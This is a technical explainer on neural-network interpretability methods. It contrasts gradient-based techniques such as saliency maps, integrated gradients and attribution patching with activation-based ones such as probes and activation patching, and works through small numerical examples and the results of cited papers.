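# Interpretability methods that need gradients and methods that need only activations

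## Gradients, activations and what makes a network non-differentiable

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Some of its methods compute derivatives through the network, which measure how strongly the output responds to a slight change in an input or an internal value. Others need no derivatives, and researchers instead record or replace the internal values while the network runs. For a network made entirely of smooth parts, the choice depends mostly on computation and accuracy, because standard software can calculate the derivatives. Some methods do not work at all for networks of on-off switches, networks that choose between discrete alternatives, or systems that nobody can write down as equations.

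### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. For a given input to the network, each unit computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. Researchers also use "activation" for the vector of numbers that a group of units produces. Weights, which are numbers learned during training, determine how strongly each unit responds to the units before it.

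Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units with activations h₁ and h₂, and one output y:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ − 3x₂
- h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- y = 2h₁ + 5h₂

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the forward pass gives z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, so h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and y = 11.

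A derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes by a tiny amount. If h₂ rises by 0.01, y rises by 0.05, so the derivative of y with respect to h₂ is 5. For quantities further back, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives along each path to the output and adds the products. The input x₂ reaches y by two paths. The path through h₁ contributes 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 and the path through h₂ contributes −3 × 1 × 5 = −15, so the derivative of y with respect to x₂ is −13. The same calculation for x₁ gives 12.

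A backward pass does this calculation for the whole network at once. It starts at the output, finds the derivatives for the last layer (here 2 and 5), multiplies them by the slope of each hidden unit (here 1 and 1), and carries the results back through the first layer's weights. Each step reuses the results of the step before, so one pass yields the derivative of y with respect to every activation. The derivatives for the inputs, (12, −13), form the gradient of y with respect to the inputs. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) works through the same two-layer case for any number of units, evaluating each unit's slope at the value it received in the forward pass. This is why the forward pass has to come first and the computer has to store its results. In training, where it is called backpropagation, the same backward pass also produces derivatives with respect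 to the weights.

Derivatives describe tiny changes and can mislead about large ones. If x₂ rises from 1 to 2, the gradient predicts that y will fall by 13. But y falls by only 3, from 11 to 8, because z₂ drops to −2 and the second hidden unit stays at zero once it gets there.

### Reading, overwriting and differentiating

Interpretability methods use three operations. Reading records an activation. Overwriting replaces an activation with another value and runs the rest of the network again. Differentiating computes a derivative through the network. In the small example, reading h₂ gives 1, overwriting it with 0 lowers y from 11 to 6, and differentiating y with respect to h₂ gives a slope of 5. The slope and the overwriting experiment agree for h₂ because y is linear in h₂, but they disagreed badly for x₂.

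Research software offers much the same operations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a library for experiments on models with downloadable weights. The operations it lists for research code include inspecting representations, intervening on them, collecting gradients, changing weights and training supplementary models. In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B to the value 10 while it processes the words "The truth is the". The model then produces "lie" rather than "truth". This experiment requires a forward pass but no derivatives.

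Splitting methods into gradient-based and activation-based usually groups activation patching with probes, because neither needs the network's gradients, but patching requires more access to the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes patching as the typical way to find the components that matter for a given behaviour. Researchers run the network on two contrasting inputs, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from recorded activations. Researchers can train a probe from a file of recordings alone, but for patching they need a working network whose activations they can replace mid-run, and a new forward pass for every component they test.

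Finer classifications can also blur this distinction. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) sorts the methods that score parts of an image into gradient-based methods, methods that use internal states, and black-box methods that only run the model forward. Grad-CAM, the best-known method in the internal group, reads the activations of a late layer but weights them by derivatives, so it too would fail if the derivatives vanished. Classifying methods by the operations they perform is safer. Only derivatives through the network under study count here. A probe may learn by gradient descent, but that gradient runs through the probe, so the network itself does not need to have one.

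### What a backward pass costs

Much of the appeal of gradients is that one backward pass computes the derivatives of an output with respect to all n activations, using a small constant multiple of the computation in one forward pass. Measuring each activation's effect by overwriting them one at a time takes n forward passes, plus one unmodified run for comparison. Finite differences, which estimate each derivative by changing an activation slightly, also take n + 1 runs, and they introduce an approximation error that a backward pass avoids. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yu. E. Nesterov's work, calls this error unavoidable for finite differences, because a large change picks up the function's curvature and the effect of a very small one is lost to rounding.

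Estimates of the constant vary because researchers count different things. Blondel and Roulet estimate about two forward passes for the whole computation, assuming each backward step takes as much computation as its forward step. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a usual figure of two to three and a guaranteed upper bound below six. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved an upper bound of five for functions built from elementary arithmetic in 1983. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues obtained the same bound for programs that contain ReLUs in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022), counting every elementary operation as one unit of work. None of these figures grows with n. For 100,000 activations, the comparison is between 100,000 forward passes and the equivalent of two to five.

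The same gap exists for methods that study parts of a prompt. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) study how a language model's output changes when one token (a word or part of a word) is removed from the prompt. Testing each token directly in a prompt of n tokens takes n evaluations of the model. Their algorithm differentiates the backward pass a second time, along random directions, and the number of evaluations it needs depends on the desired accuracy, not the length of the prompt. The accuracy guarantee holds only if the model's higher derivatives shrink fast enough, a rather strong smoothness condition that they call stability.

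Backward passes have their own drawbacks. The computer must keep every layer's activations until the pass has used them, so memory use grows with the network's depth, though the computer can store only some activations and recompute the rest. Each pass also covers only one output number, so a researcher who wants separate derivatives for fifty outputs needs fifty passes. The main drawback is that a derivative provides less information than an overwriting experiment. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) compares the two for language models. Exact patching of N components takes N interventions per prompt, while one backward pass estimates all N effects but can be far off because it misses the curvature between the old value and the new one.

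### Three ways to lose the derivative

People call a system "non-differentiable" for at least three different reasons, and the remedies differ.

**Derivatives that exist but equal zero.** Suppose the two ReLUs in the small network are replaced with threshold units, which output 1 when their input reaches zero and 0 otherwise. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both units are on and y = 7. A small change in x₂ leaves y unchanged, so the derivative is zero. But raising x₂ to 2 switches the second unit off and lowers y to 2. A backward pass therefore returns the gradient (0, 0) even though the inputs affect the output. Blondel and Roulet call such derivatives "uninformative" because they are well defined everywhere except at the jump itself but give no information about it. The same is true of argmax, which picks out the largest of several numbers. The problem only affects derivatives taken through a threshold.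 The derivative of y with respect to h₂ is still 5, because no threshold lies between h₂ and the output.

Programs that mix smooth parts with decisions can return a gradient that looks normal but is accurate only for tiny changes, which is harder to notice than a zero gradient. For example, a program might output u + 10 when u is at least 1, and u otherwise. At u = 1.01 the derivative is 1, but lowering u by 0.02 lowers the output by 10.02. Blondel and Roulet analyse the general case, in which one quantity both decides which branch of a program runs and feeds into that branch. The gradient then includes the derivative through the branch but omits the effect of the decision, and no error message appears.

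The usual fix is to replace the jump with a steep S-shaped curve, whose slope is never zero. The result is the gradient of the smoothed program rather than the original, and the computer has to evaluate both branches. Engineers who train spiking networks often keep the jump in the forward pass and use a made-up smooth slope, called a surrogate gradient, only in the backward pass.

**Discrete variables.** A derivative measures how an output responds to very small changes in an input. A yes-or-no choice, a position in a list or a word from a vocabulary can't change by small amounts, so the derivative with respect to it is undefined rather than zero. Blondel and Roulet note that looking up an entry in a list is differentiable with respect to the contents of the list but not with respect to the integer that selects the entry. A language model's first layer does this kind of lookup when it uses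 a token's number in the vocabulary to find its vector. One can differentiate with respect to that vector, but the derivative describes the effect of moving to nearby vectors, which may not correspond to any token.

Researchers can invent the missing values. Liaw and colleagues let the deletion of a token take any strength from 0 to 1 by fading the token in the model's attention scores, which determine how much each position draws on the others. They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to partially delete a token and that not every way satisfies their stability condition. A gradient obtained this way depends on a design choice that is not part of the original model.

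**Systems whose equations are unavailable.** Applying the chain rule requires knowing the operations being differentiated, so someone who can only submit inputs and collect outputs cannot use it, even if the underlying function is smooth. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that commercial interfaces to language models typically expose neither activations nor gradients, so outside users also cannot read or overwrite activations, except at the input. By contrast, the owner of a physical device with measurable internal signals may lack its equations but still be able to read those signals.

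The remaining option is to run the system many times. Fel reports that RISE, which hides random patches of an image, needs about 8,000 forward passes to explain a single classification. Finite differences also need only function evaluations, and Blondel and Roulet consider them practical for black-box functions with few dimensions. If the function is smooth and has n dimensions, finite differences recover its gradient in n + 1 runs. They don't help with a threshold unit, because a small change to its input almost always leaves the output unchanged, which gives the same zero gradient as the backward pass. A change large enough to cross the threshold does reveal the effect, but that amounts to an overwriting experiment.

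### Why the kink in a ReLU does little harm

The ReLU is not differentiable at zero, where it has a corner: its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Fel mentions this as a case where gradient-based methods assume differentiability that the network does not strictly have.

The ReLU's corner causes few problems because the function does not jump there. If an input moves gradually from one value to another, the sum of slope times distance along the path equals the change in the ReLU's output, whether or not the path crosses the corner. For a threshold unit, that sum is zero even when the output has gone from 0 to 1. Bolte and colleagues call the ReLU's property path differentiability, build their theory on it, and note that virtually all functions used in machine learning have it. Their framework excludes threshold units because it requires functions without jumps.

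Software still has to return some number for the slope at the corner, and the common libraries return 0. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) showed in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that this choice can affect training. In theory, backpropagation gives the true gradient whatever the number is, except on a set of weights with zero volume, but training on real computers can reach that set. They trained two copies of an image classifier from identical weights on identical data, one with the slope at zero set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. The copies matched exactly until step 65, when a hidden unit received an input of exactly zero, and then diverged.

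The cause was rounding. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random settings of the weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, and checked whether the choice of slope at zero changed the gradient anywhere in the dataset. It changed the gradient for all of the settings in 16-bit arithmetic, 40% in 32-bit and none in 64-bit. At 32 bits, however, only rare batches of data were affected, and the customary slope of 0 gave the most stable training. For interpretability, the flat half of the ReLU is a bigger concern than its corner. A unit with a negative input passes no derivative back, so the gradient misses the effect, through that unit, of any change large enough to activate it.

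### Training without gradients is a separate matter

Whether a finished network has usable gradients does not depend on whether it was trained with them. An evolutionary algorithm varies the weights at random and keeps the variants that score best, without computing any derivatives. If the network's units are smooth, a backward pass still works on the result. Conversely, engineers may train a binary network, whose units output one of two values, with approximate gradients computed by substituting a smooth function for those units. Once they remove the substitute, the true derivatives through the units are zero almost everywhere.

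Derivatives can also be computed without a backward pass. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) deals with forward-mode differentiation, which computes a derivative during the forward pass and keeps no record of earlier steps. Each run takes at most a constant multiple of the original computation's time, as does a backward pass. But a run gives the derivative in only one direction, so a full gradient over n inputs takes n runs. The method also needs smooth operations, as a backward pass does.

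It also matters whether the weights or the activations are discrete, because training needs derivatives with respect to the weights, while interpretability mostly needs them with respect to activations. If a network's weights can only be −1 or +1, they can't be changed in small steps, which makes training awkward. But if its units are ReLUs, its activations still vary continuously, and the derivative of the output with respect to each activation is as informative as in an ordinary network.

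## Gradient attribution: saliency maps and integrated gradients

Attribution methods score how much each input of a network contributes to one output. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, and researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the image. The simplest methods compute the scores from the gradient of that output with respect to the inputs, which requires a single backward pass.

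### Saliency and gradient times input

Karen Simonyan and colleagues proposed saliency maps for image classifiers in 2013. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe the idea as a linear approximation. Close to a particular image, the network's output behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights are the derivatives. Saliency is the size of each weight. Gradient times input, a common variant, multiplies the derivative by the input's value and keeps the sign. For an output F and an input xᵢ, the formulas are:

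- saliency: |∂F/∂xᵢ|
- gradient times input: xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

If F is a weighted sum, gradient times input is exactly the amount that each term adds. In the two-input ReLU network described earlier, the gradient at (2, 1) is (12, −13), so the saliency scores are 12 and 13, and gradient times input gives 24 and −13. These last two values add up to the output, 11, because the network has only weights and ReLUs, with no constant terms.

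Saliency maps of real images tend to look noisy. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) attributes the noise to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. Smoothing makes the maps easier to read but less faithful to the network.

### Saturated units and the path integral

A gradient can also miss an input's effect completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then saturates, meaning that increasing x further doesn't change the output. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency and gradient times input both give x a score of zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

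Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path. The user chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x. The variable α gives the fraction of the path covered so far:

- IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the saturated function with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. In practice, the method averages the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 gradient calls, so the method takes that many times as much computation as a saliency map, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

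The scores depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example F = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input scores ½. With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes along the path, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. Both results are correct, because each attributes the change in F from a different baseline. For images, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) notes that this is a problem if the classifier needs to recognise a blackbird. Some researchers average the scores from a black and a white baseline, and others use training images as baselines.

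Integrated gradients is still used, sometimes as a component of larger methods. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) explains the decisions of vision models through concepts represented in the layer before the output. The method can use integrated gradients to compute a heatmap for each concept. Because the last layer is linear, the heatmap for a group of concepts is a weighted sum of the individual heatmaps.

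### Completeness and the smoothness it assumes

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in the network's output from the baseline x′ to the input x. To prove this, let g(α) be the output at point α on the path, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x).

1. By the chain rule, the slope of g is g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at point α.
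2. Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the integrated-gradients scores.
3. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

The third step requires the change in g to equal the integral of its slope. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this is not enough, using Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. They proved completeness under two stronger conditions. F must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves, and it must be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

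Networks built from ReLUs and weights meet the first condition but can fail the second. For instance, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient where x₁ = x₂, and the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists entirely of such points. Software still returns a gradient there, for example (1, 0) or (½, ½). Both give scores that add up to the correct total of 1, but the split between the inputs depends on the software.

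Completeness does not single out integrated gradients either. Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to argue that only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy completeness and three other axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem covers only functions that never decrease, which excludes most networks, and that the claim about path methods is false without an additional axiom.

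### When the path crosses a jump

A jump in the output violates the conditions for completeness. Consider this function, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1):

- F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, plus 5 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.2

At point α on the path, both inputs equal α, so the jump comes at α = 0.6. Everywhere else both derivatives are 1, so each input scores 1. The scores total 2, but the output rises from 0 to 7, and the missing 5 is the size of the jump. Using more points along the path does not recover the missing 5, because both derivatives are still 1 however close the points come to the jump.

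More generally, if a function is smooth apart from a few jumps, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) minus the sum of the jumps along the path. If the output consists only of flat steps, as in an ensemble of decision trees, every score is zero.

This shortfall is easy to measure by subtracting the sum of the scores from F(x) − F(x′), which takes two forward passes to compute. If the path has enough points, the remainder is the net effect of the jumps. Researchers have found such shortfalls in spiking networks and in language models that route each token to a few of many subnetworks. A small shortfall does not rule out large jumps, because upward and downward jumps can cancel out.

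Smoothing the step recovers the missing 5. The 5-unit step becomes 5σ(k(x₁ + x₂ − 1.2)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and a larger k makes the curve steeper. Both derivatives are now large and equal near the old threshold, so the integral includes the rise and divides it evenly between the inputs. Each input scores 1 + 2.5 × [σ(0.8k) − σ(−1.2k)], which is 3.499 for k = 10 and approaches 3.5 as k grows, so the total approaches 7.

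A steeper curve is closer to the original step but needs more gradient calls. With k = 100, about 99% of the rise happens within a twentieth of the path. Averaging the gradient at the midpoints of 20 equal intervals gives each input a score of 1.33 instead of 3.5, while using 200 intervals gives 3.50.

The even split also depends on the choice of curve. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) points out that different smooth versions of the same step can give different scores. For example, adding ½ sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) to the expression inside σ puts fine ripples into the transition. As k grows, the function still approaches the original step, but on the path the curve is three times as steep in x₁ as in x₂, so x₁ gets 3.75 of the missing 5 and x₂ gets 1.25.

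Merrill and colleagues wanted to explain lending decisions by systems that combine decision trees with neural networks. They only allow smooth curves that stay constant along lines parallel to the boundary, which assigns the credit for a jump in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Their method finds every boundary that the path crosses, applies integrated gradients between them, and adds the credit for each jump. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies their axioms when each boundary depends on a single input, as in a tree that tests whether an applicant's income exceeds some amount. The proof does not cover diagonal boundaries such as x₁ + x₂ = 1.2, which are typical of threshold units because these units respond to weighted sums.

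### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Two other well-known methods send scores backward through the network by rules that are not true derivatives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output value and divide it among the units of the layer before, then repeat the division layer by layer. In the basic rule, each unit receives a share proportional to what it contributed. If unit i supplies zᵢⱼ (its activation times the connecting weight) to unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, then:

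- Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) × Rⱼ

The inner sum runs over all the units m that feed unit j. Implementations add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Apart from the effect of that number, the shares add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

In the two-input network, the output of 11 consists of 6 from the first hidden unit and 5 from the second. The first hidden unit received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so its 6 splits into 4 and 2. The second received 4 from x₁ and −3 from x₂, so its 5 splits into 20 and −15. The totals are 24 for x₁ and −13 for x₂, the same as gradient times input, although the calculation used no slopes.

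Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). It runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, and compares the activations. If a unit's input differs by Δz between the two runs and its output by Δh, DeepLIFT's backward pass uses the ratio Δh/Δz instead of the slope. For the saturated function, the ratio is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. This matches integrated gradients but takes only one backward pass. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) notes that DeepLIFT and the basic relevance rule are equivalent if the reference is zero and the network has no constant terms and uses only ReLU or tanh units.

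The savings come at a price. Sundararajan and colleagues object that these rules can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. The following pair is an example:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two formulas agree for all inputs. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first version and 2 and −1 for the second. True derivatives are the same for both versions wherever they exist. Relevance propagation has a more serious weakness. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods with modified backward rules and found that, for all except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the weights of the later layers. An explanation that stays the same when those weights change cannot describe how the network reaches its decision.

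Both methods can run on networks with threshold units because neither needs a slope. In the example with the 5-unit step, x₁ + x₂ changes by 2 and the step's output changes by 5, so DeepLIFT uses a ratio of 2.5. Each input scores 3.5, and the scores add up to 7. DeepLIFT recovers the jump because it compares only the two endpoints.

A threshold unit breaks DeepLIFT's assumption that Δh shrinks to zero with Δz. Suppose x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 0.999, and the change of 0.001 in their sum switches a unit on. The ratio Δh/Δz is 1,000, so the inputs score 1,000 and −999 for an output change of 1. DeepLIFT can avoid unstable ratios by using the ordinary derivative when Δz is very small, but a threshold unit's derivative is zero, so the attribution misses the jump again.

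Relevance propagation needs units that output zero when their input is zero, because it divides up the whole output rather than the change from a baseline. If threshold units replace the ReLUs in the two-input network, both units are on at (0, 0) and at (2, 1), and the output is 7 in both cases. The basic rule still gives x₁ about 21.3 and x₂ about −14.3, which add up to 7 as required. DeepLIFT with a zero reference correctly scores both inputs at zero, because moving from (0, 0) to (2, 1) doesn't change the output.

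### Complete scores can still mislead

Suppose a network has one input, and its output rises from 0 at the baseline to 3, then falls to 2 at the actual input. Completeness requires a score of 2, whatever happens in between. Someone who increases the input because its score is positive will lower the output.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values from game theory, meet both conditions. The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and must choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising a feature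 increases or decreases the output. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for moderately large ReLU networks, no decision rule can guarantee better results than random guessing. The proof keeps the model the same near the input and changes it elsewhere so that the score takes any desired value. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore receive the same score.

A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so these methods could still work better on trained networks than the theorem suggests. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the correct answers by running the network on 20 nearby values. Integrated gradients and SHAP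 were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random. The gradient is provably reliable only for small enough changes to the input.

Their alternative is to query the model directly, which requires no derivatives. For ten pixels and a model whose slope is at most 1, they calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would be enough to test whether a 5% change in the pixels alters the output by more than 1%. The test would produce no false positives and would detect over 90% of real effects.

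Later work disagrees about the cause of the problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, think completeness is not the only cause. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model might be. By this standard, even the plain gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative if the model is known to have small gradients and little curvature, or if the developer vouches that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

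Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the axioms are at fault and drop completeness. They first define scores for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build scores for other models by adding such functions together. In their two-input example, the score for x₁ is the model's average output over all values of x₂, which can be computed with forward passes alone. But their theory assumes a continuous model, so it does not yet cover models whose output jumps.

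Sarpong and Commey keep the existing methods but want researchers to report the baseline and the other choices behind the scores. This is a fair defence of integrated gradients, which divides up the change in output from a baseline and was not designed to predict the effect of a small change near the input. But people use complete scores for such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Fel reports that, in tests with users, attribution maps were good enough to identify biases in simple cases but ineffective in complex ones.

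## Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Activation patching tests which parts of a network turn an input into an output, which attribution scores for pixels or words do not show. It overwrites the activation of one part at a time, and each test takes a separate run of the network. Attribution patching estimates the results of all these tests from a single backward pass. Its estimates are nearly exact for some components and useless for others, depending mostly on how smoothly the output changes as the activation moves from its old value to its new one.

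### One patching experiment

Most patching experiments study transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads move information between token positions, and small feed-forward networks called MLPs process each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to the vector at each position, and researchers call this vector the residual stream.

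*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two short prompts and three forward passes:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

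If the third run shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. To put a number on the shift, researchers usually take the difference between the logits of the two answers, which are the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. Let f(a) be this difference in the corrupted run when the chosen component has activation a. If the component's activation is a in the corrupted run and a′ in the clean run, then:

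- effect of the patch = f(a′) − f(a)

The formula evaluates f at only two points, so f does not need to be differentiable. The network may contain thresholds, table lookups or random jumps, as long as the researcher can record its activations, replace them and run the remaining steps. If the output jumps somewhere between a and a′, the measured effect includes the jump.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* applies the method to GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million weights. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Patching the residual stream at every layer and position shows where the model holds the information about who is giving. In the early layers, only the vector at the giver's name matters. Around layers 7 and 8, the information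 moves directly to the last token. The experiment does not show how the model predicts that a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, and often use it to test patching methods.

Patching can also put a corrupted activation into the clean run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) explains that this tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for the behaviour, while restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring one does nothing, but corrupting one destroys the answer.

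### The cost of a full sweep

A sweep over N components takes N + 2 forward passes for each pair of prompts, including the two ordinary runs, and researchers usually average over many pairs. This is practical for whole layers but not for single neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, processes a 1,024-token prompt.

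Patching every edge, or connection from one component to another, also takes a lot of compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 Small with 32,491 edges and a graph of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with 179,749. Patching components in groups reduces the number of runs, but the usual shortcut is to use gradients.

### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching treats the patch as a small change and follows the slope of f. With δ = a′ − a, a first-order Taylor expansion gives:

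- f(a + δ) ≈ f(a) + δ · ∇f(a)
- estimated effect = δ · ∇f(a)

The dot means multiplying the change in each number in the activation by its derivative and adding up the products. A forward pass on each prompt gives a′ and a for every component, and one backward pass through the corrupted run gives every gradient. Nanda compares the compute each method needs for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. With a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, counting the backward pass as two, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster.

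The two-input ReLU network from earlier gives an example where the estimate works. The clean input (2, 1) gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and y = 11, and the corrupted input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and y = 4. Copying h₂ = 1 into the corrupted run raises y from 4 to 9. The derivative of y with respect to h₂ is 5 and h₂ changes by 1, so the estimate is 5 × 1 = 5, which equals the actual increase.

Patching z₂, the input to the same unit, from its corrupted value of −1 to its clean value of 1 again raises y by 5, but the estimate is 0 because the ReLU is flat at −1. Patching in the opposite direction lowers y by 5, but the estimate is a fall of 10.

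Kramár and colleagues measure neurons after their nonlinearity because this makes attribution patching's gradient estimate more accurate, though it makes no difference to an actual patch. In Pythia-410M, an open research model, Zhang and Wang found that the median error of attribution patching was 35% for neurons measured before the nonlinearity and 4% after it.

Nanda found that the estimates for GPT-2 Small were good for attention heads and most layers, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP. Overwriting a whole residual stream is a large change, and it passes through layer normalisation, which rescales the vector nonlinearly. The first MLP seems to extend the table of token vectors. Only the entries of that table occur when the model runs, so a straight line between two entries passes through values that have little meaning for the later layers.

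The reliability of attribution patching also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares both methods on models that control robots. For the model π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Attribution patching estimated a larger positive effect for one type of changed instruction than for any other, but the measured effect for that type was negative.

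### Estimating edges instead of components

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges. In a transformer, the input to a component is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. The derivative with respect to one term of a sum equals the derivative with respect to the sum, so one gradient at the receiving component serves for every edge that enters it. Here the corrupted activation goes into the clean run. If u is the output of the sending component and v the input of the receiving one, the score of the edge is:

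- (u_corrupted − u_clean) · ∂L/∂v

L is the output measure, and the derivative comes from the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass thus cover all edges.

Syed and colleagues used these scores to find circuits, which are small sets of components and edges that account for a particular behaviour. They compared edge attribution patching with ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges by activation patching and removes those with little effect, on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuits better overall, although ACDC did better on one task.

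The estimates were not accurate. On a task of completing the documentation of Python functions, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice their size. But a method only has to rank the important edges above the unimportant ones to find a circuit. Running ACDC afterwards on the remaining edges improved the result, because patching corrected some of the overestimates.

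Edge attribution patching can also fail completely in a perfectly smooth network. This happens when the output is measured by the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original ones, a popular choice that the ACDC paper recommends. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the unmodified run sits at its minimum, where every derivative is zero. Every edge therefore gets a score of zero, even though actual patches still produce positive values.

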